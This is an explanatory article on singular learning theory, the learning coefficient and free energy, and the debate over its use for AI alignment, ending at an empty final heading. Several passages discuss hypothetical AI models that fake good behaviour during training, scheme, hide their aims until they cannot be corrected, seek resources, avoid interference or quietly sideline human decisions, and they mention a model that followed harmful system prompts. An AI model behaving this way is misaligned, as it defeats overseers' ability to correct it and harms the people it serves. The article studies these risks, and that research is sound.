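# Singular learning theory as an alignment research program, and its critics

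## What the learning coefficient measures

Singular learning theory (SLT) is a branch of Bayesian statistics that describes learning in models where many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour, which much of classical statistics assumes does not happen. The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it with students and collaborators over more than two decades, and for most of that time few people outside his group worked on it. The theory applies to neural networks, the models behind modern AI. Since 2023 a group of researchers, most of them at the research organisation Timaeus and since June 2026 at Resolution, has argued that it can show how training data shapes what a network becomes. If so, it could help with AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. That argument and much of the criticism of it depend on a number called the learning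 coefficient, which roughly measures how fast the set of good parameter settings shrinks as one requires better predictions.

### Different weights, same function

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It processes an input through a series of layers, each of which multiplies what it receives by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of prediction error. In SLT the loss is usually the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer, so confident correct predictions mean a low loss. If every possible setting of the weights is a point on a map, and the loss is the height of the ground there, the resulting terrain is called the loss landscape.

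A Bayesian learner does not settle on one point of the map. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution over parameter settings that holds before any data arrives, and then reweights each setting by how well it predicted the data. The result is the posterior. After n examples, the posterior weight of a setting w is proportional to

φ(w) · exp(−n Lₙ(w)),

where φ(w) is the prior and Lₙ(w) is the loss on those n examples. The exponential is severe. With 10,000 examples, a setting whose loss is higher than another's by just 0.001 gets e⁻¹⁰ of the other's weight, or about one part in 22,000.

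Classical results about how the posterior behaves assume that the model is regular. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard definition. A model is regular if different parameters always give different probability distributions and the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the predictions change as the parameters move, is positive definite everywhere. The second condition means that moving the parameters in any direction changes the predictions to first order. A model that breaks either condition is singular.

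Neural networks break them. Many networks use a nonlinear function called a ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. Doubling the weights going into such a neuron and halving the weights coming out leaves the network's output unchanged. The mathematician Daniel Murfet, a co-author of much of the work on neural networks, told Filan on the podcast episode *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* that this symmetry would be a boring technicality if there were nothing else, since it is present more or less everywhere on the map.

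The theory is interesting because some solutions have more freedom than others. Levine (2026) gives a simple example in *Math for AI safety*. If all the weights coming out of a neuron are zero, the weights going into it can take any values, because nothing downstream depends on them. A network that solves its task without that neuron therefore has directions of free movement that a network using the neuron lacks. This freedom to move the parameters in some directions with little or no change in loss is called degeneracy.

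### Three volumes

The learning coefficient measures how degenerate a minimum of the loss is. The loss here is the population loss, which is the average over everything the data source could produce, not just the examples in hand. For a small tolerance ε, let V(ε) be the volume of the region of parameter space around the minimum where the loss is within ε of its lowest value. The learning coefficient describes how V(ε) shrinks as ε goes to zero.

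For a model with two parameters and loss w₁² + w₂², the loss surface is a round bowl. The points with loss below ε form a disc of radius √ε, so their area is πε, where the exponent of ε is 1. The same reasoning gives an exponent of d/2 for any regular model with d parameters.

The loss w₁²w₂² also has two parameters, each running from −1 to 1. It is zero whenever either parameter is zero, so its minima form a cross along the two axes. The points with loss below ε form a band around the cross, wide near the centre and thin toward the tips. The band's area is 4√ε + 2√ε · log(1/ε), where log is the natural logarithm. The exponent of ε has dropped to 1/2, and one term now includes a logarithmic factor.

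With one parameter and the loss w⁴, the minimum is again a single point, but the loss near it is much flatter than a parabola. The points with loss below ε form an interval of length 2ε^(1/4), so the exponent is 1/4, compared with 1/2 for a regular one-parameter model. A model can therefore be degenerate without a whole line of perfect solutions, if the loss is flat enough around a single minimum.

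Watanabe's theory covers all of these with one formula. As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

for some constant c. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. The whole number m is the multiplicity, which is 1 when there is no logarithm and 2 in the case of the cross. A lower λ means a more degenerate minimum, with more good settings close by. The table gives the share of the parameter space (the square, or the interval from −1 to 1) that lies within two different tolerances.

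| Loss | λ | m | Regular value d/2 | Share within ε = 0.0001 | Share within ε = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.0079% | 0.000079% |
| w₁²w₂² | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 5.6% | 0.79% |
| w⁴ | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 | 10% | 3.2% |

A more familiar measure of flatness is curvature, given by the matrix of second derivatives, or Hessian. Hoogland and van Wingerden (2023), in *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, argue that this measure fails for singular models. At the origin, every second derivative of w₁²w₂² is zero, and so is the second derivative of w⁴. A volume estimate from curvature alone would be infinite for both losses and could not distinguish them, although their true exponents differ.

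For more complicated losses, the exact calculation relies on Hironaka's resolution of singularities, a theorem of algebraic geometry. It guarantees a change of coordinates that makes the loss look like a product of powers near any point. Each coordinate then gives a candidate value, which depends on its power in the loss and on how much the change of coordinates stretches volume along it. The smallest candidate is λ, and m is the number of coordinates that tie for it. The examples above are already products of powers, or nearly so. In w₁²w₂², each parameter gives 1/2, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

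Finding the right coordinates is usually very hard. Statisticians have worked out λ by hand for particular families of models. In August 2026, Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara published what they describe as the first algorithm guaranteed to compute it for any polynomial in two variables, in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*. Networks with millions of parameters require a different method.

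### The coefficient as a number of bits

λ can also be read as an amount of information. Specifying where the good parameters are takes one bit if they fill half of the parameter space and two bits if they fill a quarter. At a tolerance of 0.0001, it takes about 13.6 bits for the round bowl, 4.2 for the cross and 3.3 for the quartic valley w⁴.

Halving the tolerance shrinks the volume by a factor of 2^λ, apart from the effect of the logarithm, so singling out the smaller region takes λ more bits. Lau and colleagues informally describe the learning coefficient as the number of extra bits needed to halve an error that is already small. The round bowl needs one bit per halving and the quartic valley a quarter of a bit. The cross needs half a bit in the limit, but only about 0.41 at a tolerance of 0.0001, because the logarithm still slows the shrinking of the volume.

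*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) turns this reading into a theorem about codes. A sender describes a model to a receiver, then sends n data points in a code based on that model. The message is longer than it would be in a code built from the true source of the data by λ log n − (m − 1) log log n, plus an amount that stays bounded as n grows. The proof assumes that the data points are independent and that the model class contains the true source. A degenerate solution takes few bits to describe because the description can be imprecise, since many nearby settings would work just as well.

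### Free energy

The same two terms govern the posterior. Take a region of parameter space around a minimum w\* and add up the unnormalised posterior weight of everything in it, that is, integrate φ(w) · exp(−n Lₙ(w)) over the region. Minus the logarithm of that total is the region's free energy, a name borrowed from physics. Low free energy means high posterior weight. Watanabe proved, under technical conditions, that for large n

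free energy ≈ n · Lₙ(w\*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n,

again up to an amount that stays bounded.

The term n · Lₙ(w\*) penalizes inaccuracy. It grows in proportion to the amount of data, so even a small disadvantage in loss eventually becomes a large penalty.

The term λ log n reflects how scarce low-loss parameters are, and its form follows from the volumes above. After n examples, the posterior still gives substantial weight to parameters whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum. These parameters occupy a volume of about n^(−λ), and the negative logarithm of that volume is λ log n. In a regular model the term becomes (d/2) log n, the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion, which statisticians have long used to choose between models of different sizes.

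The last term, −(m − 1) log log n, lowers the total to account for the extra volume the logarithm adds. It is zero when m is 1.

In the first two examples, the minimum of each loss is zero, so the two solutions can be compared as if they fitted the data equally well. At n = 10,000, log n is 9.21 and log log n is 2.22. The penalty is therefore 9.21 for the round bowl and 2.39 for the cross (half of 9.21, minus 2.22). The gap of 6.82 gives the region around the cross roughly 900 times the posterior weight of the region around the bowl. That figure ignores the bounded remainder, which matters at this sample size. Integrating directly for these two losses, with a flat prior on the square, gives a ratio of about 630. A difference in loss could easily reverse the result, since a disadvantage of 0.001 per example would add 10 to the cross's total. Because the loss term grows faster with n than the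 other terms, the region that the posterior favours can change as data accumulates.

The free energy of the whole parameter space also has an exact formula, which underlies the approximation. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives it as the average of n times the training loss over the posterior, plus the divergence of the posterior from the prior (a measure of how far the data has moved the learner from its starting beliefs). Both the exact formula and the approximation add a penalty for bad fit to a penalty for specificity.

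The learning coefficient also controls how well a Bayesian learner predicts new data from the same source. In the setting Levine describes, where the model can represent the truth exactly, the expected excess error is about λ/n. For n = 10,000, that is about 0.0001 for the round bowl and 0.00005 for the cross. This result applies to predictions averaged over the whole posterior, not to the output of any one trained network.

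Throughout the subject, the theorems concern Bayesian learning in the limit of large data, but engineers train networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the slope of the loss from a small batch of examples, moves the weights slightly downhill, and repeats. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues for the theory's importance to alignment but accepts that SGD does not necessarily find the parameters that are most probable under the posterior. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) likewise treats the match between SGD and Bayesian learning as an unproven hypothesis with some supporting evidence.

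### The local coefficient and how to estimate it

The definition, applied to the whole parameter space, gives one number for a model and its data source, but a researcher with a trained network usually wants to know about that network. The local learning coefficient (LLC) is the same exponent, computed only from the volume in a small ball around one solution w\*. Different solutions of one model can have different LLCs. Murfet gave Filan the example of a model with ten parameters. If the loss near one minimum looks like a sum of ten squares, the LLC there is 5. If the loss near another minimum, perhaps a less accurate one, looks like a sum of eight squares, it doesn't change in the other two directions and the LLC is 4.

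Strictly, the definition requires w\* to be a local minimum of the population loss. The free energy formula holds in the ball only if w\* is also at least as degenerate as any nearby point with the same loss.

Nobody can measure the volume directly in a space of millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead use a consequence of the free energy formula, which builds on earlier work by Watanabe. Disturb the weights at random around w\*, in a controlled way, and see how much the loss rises on average. Their estimator is

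LLC estimate = nβ × (average loss over the samples − loss at w\*).

The inverse temperature β sets how strongly the sampling favours low loss, and its recommended value in the theory is 1/log n. If most perturbations of the weights barely raise the loss, the solution is degenerate and the estimate is low.

The samples come from a localised posterior, in which the weight of a setting w is proportional to

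exp(−nβ Lₙ(w) − (γ/2) · ‖w − w\*‖²).

The first part of the exponent gives more weight to settings that fit the data. The second penalises distance from the trained weights w\*, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Researchers draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which starts at w\* and takes small steps. Each step moves the weights downhill on the loss for a small batch of data, pulls them back toward w\*, and adds random noise. The noise keeps the weights moving where ordinary training would let them settle. A step takes about as much compute as a step of stochastic gradient descent, which makes the method practical for large networks.

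For the round bowl with n = 10,000, β is about 0.109 and nβ about 1,086. If the spring is weak enough to ignore, the sampled points have an average loss of about 0.00092, and multiplying by 1,086 gives 1, the correct coefficient. For the cross, an exact average over the square gives about 0.39 instead of the true 0.5, because the effect of the logarithm in the volume fades slowly as nβ grows. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) uses the same loss as a test case at nβ = 10,000 and also finds an expected value below 0.5. Even perfect sampling therefore measures λ at a finite scale, and sampling in large networks is far from perfect.

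### Transformers, heads and circuits

Most of the experiments relevant to the dispute use transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each position predicts the next token. It keeps a list of numbers for each position and updates the lists layer by layer. Some layers work on each position separately, while attention layers move information between positions. Each attention layer consists of several attention heads working in parallel. Each head has its own weights, which determine what information it copies and from which earlier positions.

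A circuit is a set of such components that together carry out a recognisable computation. The best-known example is the induction circuit, which continues patterns that have already occurred in the text. Suppose an article mentions "Professor Okafor" and the word "Professor" appears again some paragraphs later. One head has already marked each token with the token before it, so the position of "Okafor" carries a record of "Professor". A second head, in a later layer, attends to positions whose record matches the current word, and so raises the probability of "Okafor" as the next token. The circuit works even for names that never appeared in training, because it depends on the repetition and not on the name.

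Researchers can also apply the sampling method to a single component, such as an attention head. They freeze all other weights at their trained values, vary only the head's weights, and record how much the loss rises. Wang and Murfet describe the average rise as a measure of the head's "slack", meaning how far its weights can move before the network's predictions get worse.

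## The case for basing alignment work on the theory

Developers cannot write values directly into a network's weights, so they choose what to train it on and hope that the right behaviour follows. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that if training data is the main means of control, alignment needs a science of how data shapes a network's internal structure and how that structure determines behaviour in situations unlike those in training. They offer SLT as a starting point for that science.

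### From data to behaviour

Most current alignment methods fit this description. Instruction tuning continues a language model's training on tasks paired with good answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards the kinds of output that people preferred in comparisons. In the 2025 talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Jesse Hoogland, the executive director of Timaeus, matches such methods with ones that make models more capable. Training a model to predict the next token of internet text gives it general abilities, and training it the same way on examples of helpful behaviour is safety fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning teaches reasoning when the reward comes from an automatic checker of mathematical answers, and it is RLHF when the reward comes from human preferences.

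Hoogland argued that data matters more than architecture or computing power because one architecture trained on different datasets gives completely different models, while different architectures trained on the same data often develop similar representations.

"Data" has to be understood broadly here. In reinforcement learning, the model's own actions produce the examples it learns from, so the developer controls a reward and an environment rather than a fixed dataset. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues accept that this is a further challenge and that it will require statistics for examples that are not independent of one another.

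As evidence that data shapes structure, proponents cite work by Andrew Saxe and colleagues showing that networks without nonlinear functions learn the strongest correlations in their data first. Small language models likewise learn common pairs of tokens, then longer phrases, and only later the induction circuit.

Two networks can score equally well and still differ inside. Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, gave the example of clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2, in *Embryology of AI*, his episode with Hoogland and Murfet. Networks can learn either of two very different algorithms that give the right answers. This is worrying because a model that only pretends to behave well during training gets the same scores as one that is really trying to help, and the difference appears after release.

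Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that testing cannot provide enough assurance for widely deployed, generally intelligent systems. Testing is still useful, since a broader test will often separate two models that a narrow one could not. Their conclusion is strongest where the dangerous difference between models appears only in circumstances that testers cannot reproduce, such as a model having real power. But it supports any method that exposes internal structure, including mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify a network's features and circuits directly. The position paper therefore uses the free energy formula to make the case for SLT in particular.

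### When the simpler solution wins

Suppose a network could settle in either of two regions of parameter space, U around a simple but misaligned solution u, or V around a complex but aligned solution v. Suppose also that the developers have done their job perfectly, so that v has the lowest possible loss. The loss gap g = L(u) − L(v) and the LLC gap Δλ = λ(v) − λ(u) are both positive.

The two regions' posterior probabilities share the same normalising total, which cancels in their ratio, so the logarithm of that ratio is the free energy of V minus the free energy of U. Putting in Watanabe's formula, and assuming that the smaller terms cancel, gives

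log [ p(U) / p(V) ] ≈ Δλ · log n − g · n.

The misaligned solution is more probable whenever the right-hand side is positive, that is, whenever

n / log n < Δλ / g.

For n above 3, the left side grows with n, so the simple solution leads until the data reaches some critical size, and the accurate one leads after that.

With an LLC gap of 50 and a loss gap of 0.001, the ratio on the right is 50,000, and the crossover comes at about n = 670,000.

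| Examples n | Simplicity advantage, 50 · log n | Accuracy penalty, 0.001 · n | Log-odds for the simple solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 460.5 | 10 | +450.5 |
| 100,000 | 575.6 | 100 | +475.6 |
| 660,000 | 670.0 | 660 | +10.0 |
| 680,000 | 671.5 | 680 | −8.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 690.8 | 1,000 | −309.2 |

The odds switch abruptly, from about 22,000 to 1 in favour of the simple solution at 660,000 examples to about 5,000 to 1 against it at 680,000. This is a phase transition in the Bayesian sense, meaning that the posterior shifts from one region to another as data accumulates.

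The loss gap is an average over all the data, so rare disagreements barely change it. If the two solutions differ on only one example in a million, and the simple one's loss is higher by 1 on that example, then g is 0.000001. With the same LLC gap, the crossover moves to about a billion examples. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect human values to involve many contingent rules, edge cases and subtle moral distinctions. A heuristic that ignored the rarest of these would be simpler, and its loss would be only slightly higher. They add that pruning and quantisation, which shrink a model so that it runs on cheaper hardware, also give up some accuracy for simplicity and could make the problem worse.

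The derivation proves that a perfect specification is not enough, because a Bayesian learner can favour another solution even when the data singles out the intended behaviour. It assumes, but does not prove, that misaligned solutions are simpler than aligned ones. If the honest model were simpler than the scheming one, the same algebra would favour the honest model.

Murfet said on The Cognitive Revolution that many people in AI safety expect a bias toward simplicity to help, because a model that schemes needs machinery beyond what the task requires, and the bias should remove it. Murfet thought this reasonable but imprecise, and gave the Windrush scandal as an example of the opposite. Britain had let people from its empire settle without papers, and later rules required documents that many of them had never had. Officials applied the rules crudely and deported some of these people, though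 the state had never set out to expel them.

The example shows that a simplified policy can do serious harm, but it gives no reason to think that harmful simplifications outnumber harmless ones. The position paper bases that claim on the idea that some unwanted patterns recur throughout the data. Gaining resources and avoiding interference are useful for almost any goal, so a model may learn them from many kinds of example. Murfet's "Queen's dilemma" describes a subtler pattern, in which a very capable system learns that human decisions are comparatively poor and sidelines them without ever openly disobeying. A model could plausibly learn these patterns, but nobody in these discussions gives a learning coefficient for them.

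### From the posterior to a training run

To apply the result to real networks, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues have to assume that SGD at a given training step favors solutions similar to those the posterior favors at some sample size, and that this sample size grows as training goes on. If so, training could pass through the simple, misaligned solution or stop there.

The best support proponents cite is an experiment in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained small transformers, with 2.65 million parameters, on sequences of 16 input-output pairs. Each input was a list of eight numbers, and the output was a weighted sum of them plus noise. The weights, which the researchers call a task, stayed fixed within a sequence, and the network had to predict each output from its input and the pairs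 before it. Every training sequence used a task from a fixed set.

A network can do this in two ways. It can memorise the training tasks and identify which one fits the current sequence, which is the most accurate method on the training data. Or it can estimate the weights from the pairs it has seen in the current sequence, using ridge regression, a standard statistical method. Ridge regression is slightly less accurate on the training tasks but also works on new ones.

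Networks trained on up to 128 tasks ended close to the memorising method, and those trained on 362 or more ended close to ridge regression. In networks trained on between 16 and 128 tasks, loss on new tasks first fell toward that of ridge regression, then rose as the networks specialised. The memorising solution's estimated LLC grew with the number of tasks, and it overtook that of ridge regression at about the number of tasks at which this reversal first appeared. In these networks, a more complex, more accurate solution replaced a simpler, less accurate one, as the crossover formula would suggest.

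In this experiment the simple solution is the one that generalises, so most people would call the early simplification an improvement. The agreement with theory is also only qualitative, because Carroll and colleagues did not use the formula to calculate the step at which a network would switch. The LLC estimates for the memorising networks unexpectedly stopped rising once there were more than 32 tasks, possibly because these networks had not fully learned the memorising method.

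A larger mismatch appears above the threshold. With enough data, the posterior always moves to the more accurate solution, yet the networks trained on many tasks never left ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the cause could be limited capacity, too little training, a loss of the ability to keep learning, or a real difference between SGD and Bayesian inference, but they don't settle on an explanation. Murfet sees this as a warning that training might never produce what the data specifies. It could also mean that the Bayesian formula doesn't correctly predict when training moves from one solution to another.

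The smaller terms that the approximation neglects, including the effect of the prior, can also move the crossover. Near the crossover in the worked example, 1,000 more examples change the log-odds by only about 0.9. If the neglected terms shifted the log-odds by 100 towards one region, the crossover would move by roughly 100,000 examples. The general tradeoff would still hold, but a forecast for a particular network would be unreliable.

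In a review of the program's founding agenda, *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (2023), the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy concluded that SLT would become the theory for understanding deep learning once two gaps were filled. Kosoy thought SLT still lacked an account of its relation to SGD and an explanation of what makes neural networks special among singular models. The first is needed because exact Bayesian inference is computationally intractable, so no real training method can be carrying it out.

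### How the aims changed

The 2023 agenda set out a more specific goal than the later position paper. If a network's important circuits form in a limited number of sudden changes, researchers could study those changes one at a time, as embryologists study the key steps in an animal's development. In the best case, they could detect a change that would produce misaligned values or a dangerous capability such as deceptiveness, and then intervene or stop training.

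The agenda also listed ways this could fail. Most structure might form gradually, or transitions might happen so often that nobody could pick out the important ones. Each transition might involve most of the network, or understanding the individual structures might not be enough to understand the whole.

Timaeus launched in October 2023 with a $142,000 grant to pursue this program. In its announcement, it conceded that nobody yet knew how common phase transitions were, or whether they made a good target for alignment. A reader asked whether anyone had shown that these transitions occur in networks larger than toy models.

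Murfet replied by separating two meanings of the term. A Bayesian phase transition is a jump of the posterior, like the one in the table above. A dynamical transition happens within a single training run, when SGD is influenced for a while by one point where the loss is flat in every direction, and then by another. In clear cases the loss curve shows a plateau, a drop and another plateau, but such a curve does not prove that a Bayesian transition underlies it. Murfet said that Bayesian transitions in larger networks were not yet established, but was reasonably confident that they exist.

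The emphasis on visible jumps later weakened. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Murfet said that nobody really expects to see hundreds of clear steps in a large model's loss curve, and that researchers need finer instruments to find structure in what looks like a smooth process.

In October 2024, in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues set out a wider aim. They proposed a correspondence between four kinds of structure: patterns in the data, the geometry of the loss landscape, the stages of training, and the computations inside the trained network. The group later named it the S4 correspondence.

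Data and architecture fix the loss landscape, because the loss is an average over the data. The landscape and the training method, with its random choices, fix the path of training, which ends at the final weights. This causal chain holds almost by definition. The S4 correspondence is the stronger claim that recognisable parts match up across the chain, so that a pattern such as nested brackets in text has its own trace in the geometry, its own moment in training and its own circuit. Wang and colleagues presented their results on transformers with two attention layers as only a beginning.

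In February 2025, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues drew two practical goals from the correspondence. "Reading" means inferring what a network has learned, with mathematical foundations that connect its internal structure to how it will generalise. "Writing", or patterning, means choosing data to produce a desired structure, which nobody in the group had yet tried in earnest. Both require working backwards along the chain, at least in part. This is much harder than showing that each link affects the next, because different algorithms might affect the geometry in the same way, and different datasets might produce the same algorithm.

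In a review the same month, Timaeus reported that it had confirmed basic predictions of SLT and run its tools on models with billions of parameters. It said these results did not establish whether the science would improve safety. It hoped to demonstrate concrete safety improvements for frontier models within six to twelve months.

Hoogland wrote in *SLT for AI Safety* (July 2025) that progress on the theory would not guarantee safety on its own and would still leave work for other areas of safety. Resolution treats SLT as one bet among several. It hopes the theory will show when to intervene in training, but does not look to it to decide what behaviour to aim for.

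These changes made the program less dependent on whether sudden transitions are common, but also harder to refute. The 2023 agenda listed four findings that would count against it, while *You Are What You Eat* has no comparable list.

### Would trial and error be enough?

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues raise two objections to their own position. One is that alignment can do without this kind of theory. Machine learning reached its present abilities with almost no theoretical understanding of how networks generalise, and empirical alignment methods might keep up without it too.

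They reply with an analogy to steam engines, which engineers improved for decades by tinkering. In Hoogland's version, a boiler on a steam packet exploded at Norwich in 1817 and killed ten people. A House of Commons committee investigated and recommended wrought iron instead of cast iron, safety valves, and pressure tests. It also asked for long-term research into how engines behave at higher temperatures and pressures. Thermodynamics followed some decades later. Hoogland compares today's evaluations of dangerous capabilities to the pressure tests and guardrails to the safety valves, and says the equivalent of thermodynamics is still missing.

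Told this way, the story partly supports the other side, because engineers could use the practical remedies that followed the explosion without waiting for a theory of heat. Hoogland does not credit thermodynamics with preventing any particular kind of accident. The position paper, citing a history by Cardwell, makes the stronger claim that safety at extreme pressures came to require thermodynamics.

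The paper also mentions nuclear power, which is a better example. Physicists understood chain reactions before anyone built a reactor, and nobody would want to find a reactor's limits by trial and error.

So the dispute depends on what kind of failures AI will produce. Boilers exploded one at a time and in public, and engineers could learn from each explosion. Labenz described an AI failure that developers could learn from in the same way. Anthropic noticed that Claude 4 was following harmful system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, and traced the problem to a safety dataset it had accidentally left out of training. The case supports the proponents' view that data shapes behaviour in ways developers do not foresee. But behavioural tests caught the problem, and Anthropic patched it without a theory of the loss landscape. The argument for theory is much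 stronger for a model that hid its aims until people could no longer correct it, because developers would have no chance to learn from that failure.

Even then, the theory would have to be developed in time. Hoogland puts the gap between the committee's request and a deeper understanding at two to five decades. Resolution thinks artificial superintelligence may arrive within a few years and is relying on automated research to speed up the work.

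### Could anyone understand enough?

The other objection is that the relationship between data, structure and generalisation may be too complicated to understand. On this view, effort should go into policy and into guardrails around deployed systems.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reply that interpretability research has already refuted the extreme version. Researchers have found a great deal of recognisable structure in large language models using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many separate features, only a few of them active at once. Larger models might be easier to understand, if greater capacity lets them converge on simpler, shared representations. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also quote the astronomer Arthur Eddington, who wrote in 1926 about how inaccessible the interior of a star had seemed before physicists learned to study it.

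Sparse autoencoders provide weaker evidence for this purpose than they appear to. On the Cognitive Revolution, Murfet praised the method but was not aware of any mathematical foundation connecting it to generalisation. According to the position paper, alignment needs that connection. Sparse autoencoders therefore show that networks contain structure people can recognise, but they don't establish whether anyone can use that structure to predict what a network will do in new conditions.

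Eddington's example has a similar weakness, besides being one success picked from a history that also contains failures. Physicists can explain a star largely through averages such as temperature and pressure, without following individual atoms. The free energy and the learning coefficient are also averages, but a safety failure may depend on what one network does with one unusual input. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues themselves call it "quite plausible" that the degree of understanding needed for safety is out of reach.

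## The objection that the coefficient does not measure the right simplicity

The crossover formula favours the solution with the lower learning coefficient. Calling that solution "simpler" suggests that people would also find the function it computes simple, and would therefore expect it to generalise to new cases. Joar Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argued that nothing in the theory justifies inferring this from a lower coefficient.

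### Where a learner's preferences come from

Skalse starts from the puzzle that a network with 500,000 parameters, trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits, usually does well on new images, while a polynomial of degree 500,000 fitted to 50,000 points looks certain to do badly. The physicist Ard Louis draws a similar contrast in slides (Louis, 2025), next to John von Neumann's quip that four parameters are enough to fit an elephant. A reader weakened the contrast by pointing out that polynomial fits often improve again as more terms are added. Still, networks can fit images with random labels, so they can express many functions that match the training data and fail everywhere else. Researchers call training's tendency to avoid those functions inductive bias.

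A Bayesian learner's inductive bias comes from its prior over parameters and its parameter-function map, which determines the function each setting of the weights computes. Watanabe's theorems hold for a very wide range of priors and maps, so Skalse concludes that the theorems alone are not enough to predict which functions a network will learn from limited data. They guarantee good predictions relative to the learner's inductive bias, and this guarantee helps only if that bias suits the world.

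Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, replied that the learning coefficient depends on the data source, the prior and the map together, so the theory doesn't ignore any of them. He is correct, and Skalse's wording was too strong, but a weaker form of Skalse's objection still holds. Anyone who knows a network's map can in principle work out its coefficients, but the general theorems give no reason to expect low coefficients at simple functions.

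### Checking the polynomial

To show how the two can come apart, Skalse invented a model with 15 parameters:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅.

The training data is the single point (1, 1), which the functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit. According to Skalse, x⁴ has the lowest learning coefficient because more directions of movement leave it unchanged, so the learner will prefer the most complicated answer. (An earlier version had the parameters in the opposite order, and Skalse reversed them after a reader noticed that the constant function had the most freedom.)

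The learning coefficient is actually 1/2 at every perfect fit, whether the function is 1 or x⁴. With squared error, the loss is u², where u = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃ + … − 1. Since θ₁ enters u linearly, u can replace θ₁ as a coordinate, and the other 14 coordinates then have no effect on the loss.

If the data instead covers many values of x, it determines the whole function, and the loss behaves like a sum of five squared errors, one for each coefficient of the polynomial. No parameter appears in more than one of these errors, so their contributions to λ add. A coefficient whose true value isn't zero acts like one ordinary parameter and adds 1/2. A coefficient whose true value is zero is a product of parameters that gives a version of the cross w₁²w₂² with more axes, and it also adds 1/2. Every polynomial in the model therefore has λ = 5/2, and only the multiplicity m differs, with m = 11 for x⁴ and m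 = 7 for the constant 1. Counting free directions is misleading here because at the centre of a cross one can move along either axis but not along both at once.

Yet the model is in fact biased toward x⁴. With a flat prior from −2 to 2 on each parameter, the volume of parameter settings that put all five coefficients within 0.01 of those of x⁴ is about 51 times the corresponding volume for 1. This is because a product of five numbers drawn from this prior is near zero much more often than it is near one. After the single observation, a Bayesian learner weights the two neighbourhoods in roughly that ratio.

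The term λ log n could not have shown this preference, since it is zero when n is 1. In the discussion under the post, Murfet stressed that a region's prior volume affects only the bounded remainder in the free energy formula. With very little data, that remainder is the only term left. So Skalse correctly identified what this learner prefers but wrongly attributed the preference to the learning coefficient.

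The one-parameter model f(x) = (1 − v³)x⁴ properly illustrates the intended point. Setting v = 0 gives x⁴, and v = 1 gives the zero function. If the truth is x⁴, the error in the coefficient of x⁴ is v³, the loss is proportional to v⁶, and the learning coefficient λ is 1/6. If the truth is zero, the error near v = 1 is about 3(1 − v), the loss is proportional to (1 − v)², and λ is 1/2. Zero is surely the simpler function, but its λ is three times as large. The coefficient of x⁴ is within 0.001 of its true value on an interval of length 0.2 around v = 0, but only on one of length about 0.0007 around v = 1.

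### What Murfet conceded

Murfet accepted in the same exchange that such models exist, and split the puzzle of generalisation into two questions. The first is how a model with more parameters than data can generalise at all, when the Bayesian information criterion penalises every parameter. Murfet thought SLT came close to answering this, apart from doubts about the limit of infinite data, the gap between SGD and Bayesian learning, and some technical conditions. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise well on the data people care about. Murfet said SLT offered no deep reason for this. Mathematicians had results on the coefficients of only a few special kinds of network, such as shallow ReLU networks and deep networks without nonlinear functions. Nobody could say what separates neural networks from other singular models, or what makes a dataset "natural".

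Skalse replied that this was exactly the criticism, and he did not find it very mysterious how generalisation is possible.

Part of the quarrel was about publicity. Hoogland had published an introduction called "Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick", and Liam Carroll, who later led the regression experiment, one called "Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor". Murfet had met people at a workshop in Berkeley who believed that SLT had explained why networks generalise. In the thread, Murfet agreed that the criticism of the messaging was fair, but not that the articles made false claims. Carroll defended the title as a way to get attention for a theory that almost nobody knew.

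Murfet also maintained that the theory makes the problem smaller. For a network drawn at random from the posterior, the expected loss on new data is approximately

L₀ + (λ + ν)/n,

where L₀ is roughly the loss at the solution and ν, the singular fluctuation, is another quantity from Watanabe's theory. To explain why networks generalise, one would have to explain why all three are low on natural data. Skalse called this reduction relevant and non-trivial but expected more from studying the parameter-function map directly. Both thought SLT could help with phase transitions, and Murfet said that its value at that point lay there and in understanding emergent structure, not in explaining generalisation.

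### Short programs and robust ones

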